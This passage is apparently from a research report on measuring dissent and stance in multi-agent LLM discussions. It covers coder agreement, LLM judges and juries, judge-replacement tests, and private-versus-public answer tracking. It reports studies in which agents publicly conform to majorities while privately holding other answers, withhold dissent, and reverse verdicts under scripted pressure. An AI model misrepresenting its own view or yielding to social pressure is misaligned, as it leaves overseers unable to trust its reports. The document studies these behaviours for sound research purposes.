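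Training coders doesn't guarantee better agreement. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) had two coders score 200 speeches, or parts of speeches, from British House of Commons debates on public safety. The main aim was to see whether language models could replace one of the coders. The coders practised on other transcripts in two training sessions and then worked independently. They scored three qualities from the Discourse Quality Index, a standard scheme for judging debate: how well speakers justified their claims, how respectfully they spoke of social groups, and whether they engaged with counterarguments. Both coefficients below are weighted, so near misses count as partial agreement. The last two columns show how many speeches each coder gave a particular label.

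| Quality scored | AC1 | Kappa | Label | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.12 | Sophisticated justification | 19 | 1 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | Explicit derogation of a group | 6 | 0 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | Substantive engagement with the other side | 95 | 2 |

Liu had planned to use kappa as the main measure, with AC1 as a safeguard against the paradox, and switched to AC1 as the main measure when the labels proved lopsided. The thesis discloses the change and reports both measures. But a high AC1 can hide disagreement about individual labels. AC1 for respect for groups is 0.94, which looks excellent, although the coders never agreed that a speaker had derogated a group, because only one of them ever used that label. On substantive engagement, the two coders' label counts were 95 and 2, so label-specific agreement can't exceed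 2 × 2 ÷ (95 + 2), or 0.04.

Counterarguments are the quality most relevant to this report, because the coder has to decide whether a speaker dealt with the other side's view. The coders chose opposite ends of the scale on 85 of the 200 speeches, which Liu attributes to the codebook. One coder gave the top score to any real engagement with an opposing position, even if the speaker reframed it, while the other required an explicit rebuttal that named the position. Liu considers both readings defensible and proposes rewriting the definition with worked examples. It may also matter that the more generous coder had written the codebook and knew what it was meant to say.

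### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about what to do when coders differ. The traditional view is that every text has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, which better training and a final ruling should remove. Some disagreement is clearly noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the labelling software as causes of invalid labels, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adds drifting attention.

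The opposing view, often called perspectivism, is that people can reasonably read the same text differently and researchers should keep the full set of labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic posts, reviews the evidence. When people judged whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and it was too systematic to be noise alone. Annotators' beliefs and identities also influence what they find offensive. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, argue that majority voting filters out the perspectives of people with less common values. They group labels by the values behind them, for instance by clustering the written reasons that accompany the labels, and train a model to make well-calibrated predictions for every group.

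Disagreement in the same data can come from both error and real differences of reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what coders believe the correct label to be from each coder's inconsistency in applying their own belief. One practical way to tell these apart is to have coders label some of the same utterances again a few weeks later. Coders who contradict their own earlier labels are making errors, while two coders who each repeat their labels and still differ have a real difference of reading. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), on labelling the unstated link between two passages, instead examines the cues behind each label to estimate how much of the variation is error.

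*From Ground Truth to Measurement* lists stance among the tasks where disagreement reflects real differences of interpretation, but this is only partly true for value questions. People who disagree about whether younger patients should come first can still agree about what Agent 8 wrote. "I oppose this" expresses opposition whatever the coder thinks of the policy, and a coder who labels it otherwise has made a mistake. So for recording who took which side, the traditional approach of training coders, finding out why they differ, and settling on a label is mostly right.

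Keeping the distribution of coders' judgments suits questions whose answers depend on the reader. One example is whether "some raised concerns about fairness" is a fair account of three firm objections, since members of the ethics committee will interpret the sentence differently. If three of five coders consider it adequate and two don't, the result should be recorded as three to two. The same applies to an utterance that remains ambiguous after discussion. Suppose an opponent of priority writes, "I suppose we all know what this would mean for some families", and only the two coders who themselves oppose priority recognise an objection. A majority vote would remove the opponent's view from the data before the summary was assessed.

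### A working procedure

Coders first test the codebook on utterances outside the final set. About fifty are usually enough to expose the worst gaps, provided they include some dissent. The coders label them separately, compare how often each of them used each label, and discuss the cases where they differ. If one coder has marked substantive engagement in half the speeches and the other in almost none, as in Liu's study, the definition needs rewriting before the real coding begins. If the codebook changes after that, the coders have to relabel the utterances they have already coded.

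Two coders then label the final set independently, without seeing each other's labels or the agents' private answers. A coder who knows that Agent 8 opposes priority in private will tend to find opposition in whatever it writes. The analyst calculates agreement from these original labels, before any discussion, because agreement would always be perfect once the coders had resolved their differences. *Move Fast and Mend Things* follows this order. Its published agreement figures are from before its annotators resolved their differences by consensus, which they did only for the set later used to test models.

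In the worked example, at least one coder saw dissent in only ten of the 100 utterances, too few for a dependable estimate of dissent-specific agreement. At that rate, both coders would have to label a thousand utterances to get a hundred such cases. When dissent is this rare, oversampling it takes less labeling. Researchers can pick out likely dissent with a list of keywords or a rough first pass by a language model, then add a random sample of the remaining utterances to catch dissent the filter missed.

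The results then need weighting. For example, suppose the filter selects 100 of 1,000 utterances, and the coders label all of these and a random 100 of the other 900. In the first sample, both coders mark 40 utterances as dissent and they split on 10. In the second, they split on two and agree that the other 98 are not dissent. Pooling the samples without weights gives a dissent-specific agreement of 80 ÷ (80 + 12), or 0.87. But each utterance in the second sample represents nine, so its two splits count as 18, and the figure for the whole discussion is 80 ÷ (80 + 28), or 0.74. Without the weights, the coders would appear more reliable than they are, because the filter tends to select obvious dissent.

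The next step is adjudication, in which a third person, or the two coders together, reviews every disagreement and records its cause and the final label. If a coder made a slip, the label can be corrected. If the codebook has a gap, it needs a new rule, which the coders should apply to all similar utterances, including those they agreed on. If both readings are still defensible, both labels should stay in the data. The published file should always include the original labels, so that others can check whether adjudication systematically made dissent look milder.

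Coders may agree closely because they share a blind spot. For example, two supporters of priority may both mistake a guarded objection for a request for more detail. The team coding the ventilator discussion should therefore include at least one supporter and one opponent, identified by asking coders for their own views before they start. Demographic variety is a poor substitute. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), on labelling moral content in texts, cites evidence that when models improve by learning about the annotators, the improvement often comes from individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. With both views on the team, the analyst can check whether the opponent marks dissent more often than the supporter does. If so, a short written reason for each disputed label will help to show whether the opponent is noticing objections that the supporter overlooks or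 reading them into neutral remarks.

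## Scoring stance with trained classifiers and language-model judges

Hand coding works for one discussion among ten agents, but an analyst comparing hundreds of discussions needs software to do most of the labelling. The available scorers work on different principles, so they make different mistakes on the same utterance.

Suppose that in round two Agent 8 writes only, "A patient of seventy has a life worth exactly as much as a patient of twenty." A human coder who has followed the discussion will label this as opposition. Software may mislabel it because the sentence implies the stance without mentioning ventilators or priority.

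### Four ways to score one utterance

A fine-tuned encoder is a fairly small language model that turns text into numbers and that researchers have trained further on texts labeled for stance. The analyst gives it the target, "younger patients should get priority for ventilators when there are too few", followed by the utterance, Agent 8's sentence, as a single input. Because the model processes both at once, it can connect "younger" in the target with "seventy" and "twenty" in the utterance. Its last layer produces a probability for each label, for example 0.15 for support, 0.25 for neither and 0.60 for opposition, and the analyst picks the most probable label.

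Once trained, such a model takes little compute to run, but training it usually takes hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. What it learns is also specific to the targets in those texts. Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *MMDS-Bench*, distinguish models used on the targets they were trained on, models that apply what they learned to a related target, and "zero-shot" models used on a target without any examples of it. A model trained on tweets about abortion may mostly have learned which words each side of that debate uses, which won't help with ventilators. A model trained on the right target can still learn shortcuts. If opponents of priority often write "a life's worth", the model may treat the phrase as opposition and mislabel a supporter who quotes Agent 8 in order to disagree.

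An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To measure stance, the analyst writes a hypothesis for each side, such as "The speaker opposes priority for younger patients", and checks which one the utterance implies. This needs no stance labels, since researchers train these models on general pairs of sentences. However, speakers often convey a stance without strictly implying it. Someone could believe that a seventy-year-old's life is worth as much as a twenty-year-old's and still favour the younger patient, who stands to lose more years. A strict entailment model should therefore classify Agent 8's sentence as "neither", even though every participant in the discussion understands the stance it conveys.

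Embedding similarity takes the least computation but is the least suitable method. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The analyst embeds a model statement for each side and assigns the utterance to the nearer one. But opposed statements about the same policy are also about similar things, so their lists can be similar too. A simplified embedding might have three numbers, for how much the text concerns ventilators, how much it concerns age, and which side it takes. "Younger patients should get ventilators first" might be (3, 3, 1), and the same sentence with "should not" might be (3, 3, −1). The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the lists number by number, adds the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. For these two sentences it is (9 + 9 − 1) ÷ 19, or 0.89. A supporter who writes only "Youth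 first" might be (0, 3, 1) and would score just 0.73 against the first sentence, which is lower than the opponent's score.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none has such a clear meaning. They still tend to reflect a message's topic more than its side, so the method is better at finding messages about equal worth than at sorting them into for and against.

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the codebook (the target, label definitions and rules such as "attribute a reported view to its holder"), the preceding turns and the utterance, and the judge returns one label. Of the four methods, only this one can take a written rule about reported speech directly. It needs no training data, but it does need a labelled sample for checking. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used Llama3-70B this way to rate documents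 from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive) on US Supreme Court decisions, with "Not related" as a further option. On 80 documents that the researchers also labelled by hand, the Spearman correlation between model and human labels was 0.68.

Spearman correlation compares rankings, so that figure can't show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. If every document's correct score were between 1 and 4, a judge that scored each one a point too high would have a perfect correlation, but it would rate every mild opponent (2) as neutral (3).

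All four can misclassify irony. If an opponent writes, "Splendid, and the over-sixties can save us the trouble by staying at home", an encoder may rely on the word "splendid" and an entailment model on the literal meaning. An LLM judge is more likely to score the remark correctly if its input includes the earlier turns, but replies remain difficult for it too. Ding and colleagues collected 3,482 pairs of posts and replies from X, all with images, and labelled how each reply responded to the post, using labels such as agree, disagree, query and unrelated. Their annotators marked 56.1% of the replies as relying on sarcasm, memes or other non-literal expression.

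The best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 79.9% of the pairs correctly, but its macro-F1, an average that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, was 42.2 out of 100. On a subset of 800 pairs, it scored about 4.9 out of 5 for understanding the post and the reply separately, but 4.3 for understanding how the reply responded to the post. These scores are approximate because they came from other language models. Text-only discussions should be easier to label than memes, but the gap between accuracy and macro-F1 suggests that a model can label most pairs correctly and still do poorly on rare labels.

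| Scorer | What the analyst must supply | Cost of a run | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | Many labelled texts, preferably on the same target | Low | Unseen targets, quoted views, irony |
| Entailment model | A hypothesis for each side | Low | Implicit stance, irony |
| Embedding similarity | Model statements for each side | Very low | Opposed statements on one topic |
| LLM judge | A codebook prompt and a labelled sample for checking | One call to a large model per utterance | Hedged statements, irony, sensitivity to the prompt |
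| Jury of LLM judges | The same, tested on several models | One call per judge per utterance | Errors that the judges share |

### What a jury adds

A jury is a set of LLM judges that score the same text separately. The analyst then takes the majority label or the median score. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a jury to test whether language models change their political stance to match the wording of a question. Three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) placed each free-text answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the median.

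To validate the jury, three members of the research team rated the same 200 answers, spread evenly over ten political topics. The human consensus is the median of their three ratings. In the last column, two ratings match if both are below the neutral midpoint, both are on it, or both are above it.

| Comparison | Correlation (r) | Identical score | Within one point | Same side of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
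| Human consensus and jury median | 0.85 | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Two humans (average of three pairs) | 0.77 | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| Two LLM judges (average of three pairs) | 0.79 | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |

The jury agrees with the human consensus better than one human agrees with another. That doesn't mean the jury is better than a human, because taking a median removes some individual error from both sides of the first row's comparison. The jury also didn't clearly improve on its best member, Command A, which alone correlated with the human consensus at 0.87.

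The jury and humans scored 95.0% of the 200 answers within one point of each other, but agreed on only 80.5% about whether the answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. This gap is important for a minority position. Of the 39 answers they classified differently, at most ten were more than one point apart, so at least 29 of the disagreements were a single step between neutral and mild support or mild opposition. The jury and humans rarely confused support with opposition, and mostly disagreed about whether a mild statement took a side at all.

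An opponent who has begun to hedge writes that kind of statement. "I still lean against this" belongs at 2 on a scale where 1 is firm opposition. A score of 3 would remove it from the count of opponents but still count as "within one point". If the scorer had an independent 80.5% chance of placing each of the three opponents on the correct side, it would place all three correctly only 52% of the time (0.805 cubed). The chance for hedged statements is probably lower, since 80.5% is an average that includes blunt ones.

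Human labels don't settle these cases either. One of the three annotators agreed noticeably less with the other two and used the middle of the scale more. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues think this person may have defaulted to neutral when an answer hedged or declined to take a clear position. If a second annotator had labelled the same way, the consensus would have moved towards neutral, and a jury that recognised mild dissent would have scored worse against it.

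The choice of judge affected some of the study's results more than others. The researchers asked each question in two versions, using each side's preferred term, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and measured how far the average stance moved. Using a single judge instead of the jury changed this measure by only 0.09 points on average. The researchers also counted reversals, in which a model took one side under one term and the other side under the other. Among seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the reversal rate was 9.8% of pairs with the jury, 7.8% with Command A as the only judge, and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout as the only judge.

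Small differences in how judges use the scale have little effect on averages, but they can change counts that depend on which scores cross the midpoint. The number of dissenters in a group is such a count, so a report should give it for each judge as well as for the jury.

The validation is also limited because all 200 answers came from open-weight models. On answers from three closed models, pairs of judges chose the same side in only 39.7% to 57.8% of cases, compared with 70.2% to 78.1% for the open-weight models, and no human ratings show which judge was right. A jury validated on one kind of agent therefore needs to be checked again when it is used on another.

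### Leanings, wording and shared errors

A language model whose answers lean to one side of a question may also lean that way when it labels other people's opinions. Xu and colleagues compared eight models' answers on 32 Supreme Court cases with the stance of documents in large public training collections. The answers tracked the documents' stance but showed no strong correlation with the views of surveyed Americans. However, Llama3-70B, one of the eight models, also scored the documents. If its leanings biased its scores, the documents would appear to share those leanings more than they do. The hand-labelled sample offers some protection against this bias, but its 80 documents are spread over 32 cases, which leaves only two or three for each.

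Analysts can test whether a judge favors one side by calculating its sensitivity separately for each side. If a judge catches 95% of the statements that support priority for younger patients but only 80% of those that oppose it, and opponents are the minority, its errors will make that minority look smaller than it is. Analysts can also write pairs of statements that take opposite sides but are equally firm and polite, then check whether the judge treats them alike.

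Wording is a related risk. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, and found that changing a term reversed the side that models took in 24.0% of pairs for open-weight models and 7.3% for closed models. These figures reflect the models' own opinions, so they are not error rates for labelling, but they are still a good reason to keep a loaded phrase such as "age discrimination" out of the codebook prompt.

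*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests the stability of model verdicts. Nine models judged texts on 14 tasks, including how far answers to political prompts hedged or refused. The researchers first repeated the request, added a random string to the prompt, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, none of which should change a verdict. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. Dissent made up only 6% of each coder's labels in the earlier example of 100 utterances, so instability on this scale could be as large as the amount of dissent being measured. The researchers chose borderline texts, which should raise the rates, but hedged dissent is also borderline.

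They then challenged the verdicts. Repeated scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of them, depending on the model, and a second language model arguing against the judge changed 62% to 91%. One script, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 54.0% of yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and 31.6% of verdicts on a five-point scale. In the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes caused by scripted objections moved away from the correct label.

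Most pipelines ask a judge once and don't challenge its answer, so the 2% to 9% range is the more relevant one. The challenges do show that asking a judge "Are you sure?" is a poor way to catch its errors, and that jurors, like coders, should label independently. A prompt should also leave out the group's final decision. Chehbouni and colleagues list a "bandwagon" bias towards majority opinions among the known faults of LLM judges, and a judge told that seven of ten agents supported priority may label an ambiguous eighth as support. They also describe evidence that judges give higher scores to text from their own model family. That evidence concerns the quality of text, not its stance, but using a judge from a different family than the agents takes little extra effort.

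*Jagged Judges* may make the five-point scale look better than it is, because the paper counted a change on that scale only if the score moved by at least two points. A judge that scored a mild objection 2 and then 3 counts as stable, even though the objection is no longer in the tally.

In the same study, the best predictor of whether a verdict would change was how many of the nine judges had initially agreed on it. The average absolute correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for whether a judge repeated its own answer. An analyst can therefore find doubtful labels easily by checking where the judges disagreed, then send those utterances to human coders and spend little time on the rest.

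Unanimity among judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of veiled objections. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would miss about 22%. If all three miss the same objections, the vote still misses 30%, even though the judges agree perfectly. If each judge independently misses 60%, voting raises the miss rate to about 65%. When dissent is rare, it is safer to send a coder every utterance that any judge marks, along with the usual random sample of the rest.

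### Whether the score measures the right thing

A judge can be stable and unbiased between the sides and still measure something other than what the analyst wants. In a position paper that draws on other researchers' experiments, Chehbouni and colleagues base their case against the rapid adoption of LLM judges on this distinction between reliability (how free scores are from random error) and validity (whether scores reflect the intended concept). They argue that most support for LLM judges consists of correlations with human scores, which prove little when the human scores rest on vague definitions.

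Chehbouni and colleagues use the example of SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of news summaries. The raters had a written definition of fluency. Three later studies tested LLM judges against those same ratings, but one added a confusing remark about "disfluency" to the definition, one wrote its own, and one gave none. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite findings that LLM judges apply criteria differently from how the prompt defines them, and mix up criteria that should be separate. For instance, a judge of stance strength might score an objection as weak because it is courteous.

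The objection is most serious for contested concepts such as hate speech, where people disagree about what the label covers. LLM judges tend to agree with each other more than people do. If an analyst treats that agreement as a sign of quality, the judges' shared interpretation replaces a dispute among humans.

The main reply comes from studies of how well models agree with human annotators. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three expert annotators scored the same 1,994 answers to factual questions as wrong, partly right or right. Han and colleagues accept the criticism in part, finding that correlation alone was too lenient a test. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80). A judge that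 is always slightly too harsh can pass the first test and fail the second. Still, half of the models scored much as a trained person does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLM judges are generally unfit for the work.

But everyone in that study had a reference answer, so there was little dispute about what counted as right. Stance falls between that task and hate speech in how settled the right label is. For a plain statement such as "I oppose this", agreement with careful coders is good evidence that a judge can find the right label. "I still see some difficulties here" is less clear, and in the validation of the political jury, two humans put the same answer on different sides of neutral about a quarter of the time. Such statements have no settled human label for a judge to match, and a high agreement score would mostly reflect the easier cases.

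### Deciding whether a judge may replace a coder

Even with clear definitions, an analyst can't decide whether to trust a judge from a figure such as 85% agreement alone, because human coders don't agree perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test requires at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts that they have labelled.

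The analyst sets one coder aside, say coder A, and compares two things on each utterance: how well the judge's label matches those of coders B and C, and how well A's label does. The judge gets a point when it matches at least as well as A, and A gets a point when A matches at least as well as the judge, so a tie gives a point to both. Let d be A's point minus the judge's on each utterance. The test statistic is

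t = (average of d − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of utterances. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a judge costs much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If t is far enough below zero, the judge beats coder A. The analyst repeats this for every coder, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them.

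For nine of the ten datasets in their experiments, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where all the models they tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape. A judge that has passed a test for direction of stance would therefore need a separate test for strength.

When dissent is rare, the basic version can pass a judge that never detects it. Suppose three skilled coders label 100 utterances from the ventilator discussion. All three mark "no dissent" on 90 and "dissent" on four. On the other six, only one coder marks dissent, and each coder does so twice. Suppose also that the judge answers "no dissent" every time. Against coder A, it loses on the four unanimous objections, wins on the two that only A marked, and ties on the remaining 94. The average of d is (4 − 2) ÷ 100, or 0.02,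 far below the allowance of 0.15, and t is about −5.3. By symmetry, the judge beats all three coders and passes.

Calderon and colleagues propose modified versions of the test for unbalanced labels and for respecting minority opinions, which anyone measuring dissent should treat as necessary. Oversampling cases likely to contain dissent also helps, as it does with human coders. If the 100 cases included 40 unanimous objections instead of four, and the same six split cases, the average of d would rise to 0.38 and the empty judge would fail.

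*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that handles this case without extra sampling. The test repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if, in about 95% of the draws, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the gap between human alpha and 1. In the example of 100 utterances, human alpha is about 0.65, so the permitted loss is about 0.035. A judge that always answers "no dissent" lowers alpha to about 0.31 and clearly fails, because alpha is sensitive to rare labels. Unlike the older test, this one also works when different people have labelled different texts.

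Many judges fail the test. Across 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 47.3% when each used its best prompt. More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Judges passed in 37.3% of combinations with a plain instruction, 35.3% with either step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, and 41.3% with a majority vote over several prompts. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech or persuasion. Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts on one set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine judging set-ups that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

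Both tests reward agreement with most of the coders, a weakness they share with the comparison of GPT-4o and the four students. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate labels, the best possible judge under their procedure always predicts the majority vote. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators who read the same texts differently. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

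They suggest two remedies. One is to fail a judge that raises agreement by more than the permitted margin, because it hides real variation among people. The other is to run the test separately within each group. For the ventilator discussion, this requires at least three coders who support priority for younger patients and three who oppose it, all labelling the same utterances. That is a large team for a modest study, but about 100 utterances are often enough. A judge that passes with the supporters but fails with the opponents should not be used to count the dissent.

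## Following each position through a discussion

A scorer that finds Agent 8 opposed in round one and in favour in round three can't tell whether the others persuaded it or it only went along in public. There is also a third possibility: Agent 8 may have given a different answer simply because someone asked again. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs four records of each agent:

1. Before the discussion, the experimenter asks each agent separately where it stands on the target.
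2. During the discussion, a scorer labels every turn, including turns that take no side.
3. After each round, the experimenter asks each agent again in private. This private probe includes the discussion so far, but its answer never enters the discussion or the agent's own later context.
4. In a separate control run, a copy of each agent starts from the same first answer and reconsiders it once per round without seeing any other agent's message.

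Suppose Agent 8 opposes priority in its first private answer. Its later records then point to different explanations:

| Explanation | Last message | Last private answer | Copy that reconsidered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer influence, possibly persuasion | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
| Public compliance | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| Silence | Takes no side | Opposes | Opposes |
| Unspoken change | Opposes or takes no side | Supports | Opposes |
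| Instability | Any | Supports | Supports |

When an agent changes its private answer and its copy doesn't, the cause may be a good argument or only that seven others disagreed. Another version of the discussion, in which agents see each other's positions but not the reasons, helps to distinguish these causes. If Agent 8 changes its answer only when it can see the reasons, the reasons probably mattered.

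### Answers that change without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran these comparisons with five GPT-4o agents on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents' first answers differed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing those answers with the reasoning.

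Agents that saw their peers' answers changed 46.9% of their own, while agents that reconsidered alone changed 37.0%. Without this control, a reader would probably have attributed all the changes in the first group to the peers.

Hao and colleagues then looked only at the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. In 29.3% of these, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' positions. In another 487 pairs, it switched to a peer's answer only when it also saw their reasoning. This is the closest the design comes to isolating persuasion by argument.

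The 29.3% probably still includes some instability. One control run shows only the changes that occur in that run, and the published counts imply that in 581 pairs the agent did the reverse, changing its answer alone but keeping it after seeing its peers. Running the control several times for each agent would give a better estimate of how often the agent changes its answer by chance.

How often a model changes its answers without peers depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, the rate was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On a set of harder science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The control therefore has to use the same model and the same wording as the discussion.

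Switching that happens without discussion matters a great deal in a small group. If copies of the three ventilator opponents each had a 37% chance of switching when alone, about one would switch on average without any discussion. A drop from three opponents to two would then be no evidence that the majority had influenced anyone.

### Private answers and public messages

Huang and colleagues ran 16-round discussions among ten agents and privately probed the agents after every round. When three agents kept pushing a false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of the turns after they first saw it, but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Without such agents, 0.6% of participants ended with the false answer.

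In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round began, so timing is unlikely to explain most of the gap. It could explain some of the remaining cases, because the probe came after the round and an agent might have spoken first and changed its answer only after reading a later message.

The wording of the original probe was another possible cause. It asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, which an agent could read as a request to report what the group had said. When Huang and colleagues went back to the saved transcripts and asked for the agent's own view, agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers. The researchers also asked what the group had concluded, and in 13.7% of cases an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer while giving the true one as its own. A study of values should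 ask both questions, because an agent that answers "support" may only be reporting the majority's position.

Other experiments find a gap in the opposite direction. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents into each of 100 discussions of norms and policies, such as returning to the office or tipping. In each discussion, 16 agents were told to privately oppose the policy and four to favour it. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the assigned opponents went on to "conform" in public.

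That figure includes agents who never publicly expressed support. The scorer used keyword counts to place each agent between −1 (opposition) and +1 (support), and anyone at 0 or above counted as conforming. If one ventilator opponent wrote "I support priority", another wrote "we should also check the oxygen supply" and a third objected, the conformity rate would be 67%, although only one of them had expressed support. A check against human labels suggested that the scorer undercounted conformity under this definition, so the problem is more the definition than the keyword counts.

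The prompts also told opponents that they wanted to fit in and not be difficult. When YS removed that goal and the hint that everyone else agreed, conformity fell to between 52% and 92%, so the instructions explain only part of the effect. A bigger limitation for tracking positions is that the private question came only before the discussion, so the design can't show whether opponents changed their private answers or only complied in public.

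Agents can also misjudge each other's views. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tests what happens when agents infer the group's private preferences from ambiguous public comments, then compares the public outcome with the recorded private decisions. In the ventilator discussion, the experimenter could ask each agent how many of the other nine oppose priority. An agent that opposes priority and answers "none" may be staying quiet because it wrongly believes it is the only opponent.

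In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) use agents' private and public answers to calculate rates of withholding and internalisation. An agent has an opportunity to dissent when its last private answer differs from the majority answer it can see. If it then publicly states the majority answer, the turn counts as withholding. If its private answer from the same round has also changed to the majority answer, the turn counts as both withholding and internalisation.

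Suppose the three ventilator opponents have eight such opportunities over three rounds and write "support" on five of them. On two of those five, the private answer has changed too. The withholding rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 63%, and the internalisation rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The other three turns are public compliance in the ordinary sense, where the agent writes "support" but still answers "oppose" in private. The name "withholding" is slightly misleading, because the rate also counts the two turns in which the agent no longer had any dissent to withhold.

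These definitions assume that every message states an answer, so messages that hedge or change the subject need a separate count. The agents' instructions also affect the rates. Mansuri and colleagues found less withholding when they told agents to answer honestly and more when they told agents to value cohesion, so a report should print the instructions next to the rates.

### Looking inside the model

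A private answer is still something a model writes in response to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tried to find out what remains inside a model when it gives in to a majority. They used factual questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is, a model has to get from the building to Spain, then to Madrid. An agent answered alone, then answered again after scripted peers all asserted a wrong answer. Neither the agent nor the peers mentioned the middle step.

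Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity as the agent began its second answer, using a method called the Jacobian lens to translate that activity into a ranking of words the model was close to producing. They measured how often the middle step of the agent's first answer ranked among the top 100, minus how often an unrelated control did. Among agents that had given in to the majority, this score was 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24 for three models and 0.03 for a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. So in three of the models, a premise of the abandoned answer was often still present while the agent stated the majority's answer.

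Ni and Zou say this doesn't show what the agent believes. A model can work out the middle step from the question alone, whatever it goes on to answer. When they hid the agent's earlier answer, the original step was readable in all four models. On average, agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind their peers' wrong answer. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the original step brought back the original answer in some cases, but only in the two Qwen models.

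A low score doesn't show that agents no longer hold the premise, either. When a coordinator told agents to state a set answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 in one model and to 0.04 or less in the others. Because the agents had been told what to say, the drop gives no reason to think they had changed their minds.

Value questions make the reading harder to interpret. A model needs the idea of Spain to reach the answer "Madrid", but both opponents of priority and a supporter replying to Agent 8 have to process the idea that "a life's worth does not depend on age". Finding that idea inside a model therefore would not reveal which side the agent was on.

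In this study, Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer to match the majority on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. For Llama, hiding the earlier answer lowered the rate from 90% to 71%. The discussion, the private probes and the control must therefore either all show agents their own earlier answers or all hide them. Otherwise, a difference between those records may come from the set-up.

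### From facts to values

The studies by Hao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues both used factual questions with a correct answer. Their procedures also work for value questions, because we can record whether an agent changed its answer without knowing which answer is right. Their percentages don't carry over, and neither does any judgement of whether a change was good. Hao and colleagues found that 349 of the 960 switches to a peer's answer corrected a mistake and 295 introduced one, but Agent 8's switch can't be classified that way because value questions have no answer key.

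The gap between public and private answers could go in either direction. The transcript would overstate the remaining private opposition if ventilator opponents behaved like the agents in Huang's study, but understate it if they complied in public and kept their private answers. A fixed correction to the public count would therefore be unreliable, so the private answers have to be collected each time.

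On opinion questions, answers can be much more stable than in Hao's figures. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Before each turn, Qian instructed the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement with the other speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their first choices in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

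An analyst who labelled only agreement with the previous speaker, not stance on the target, would have seen large swings in a debate where hardly any position changed.

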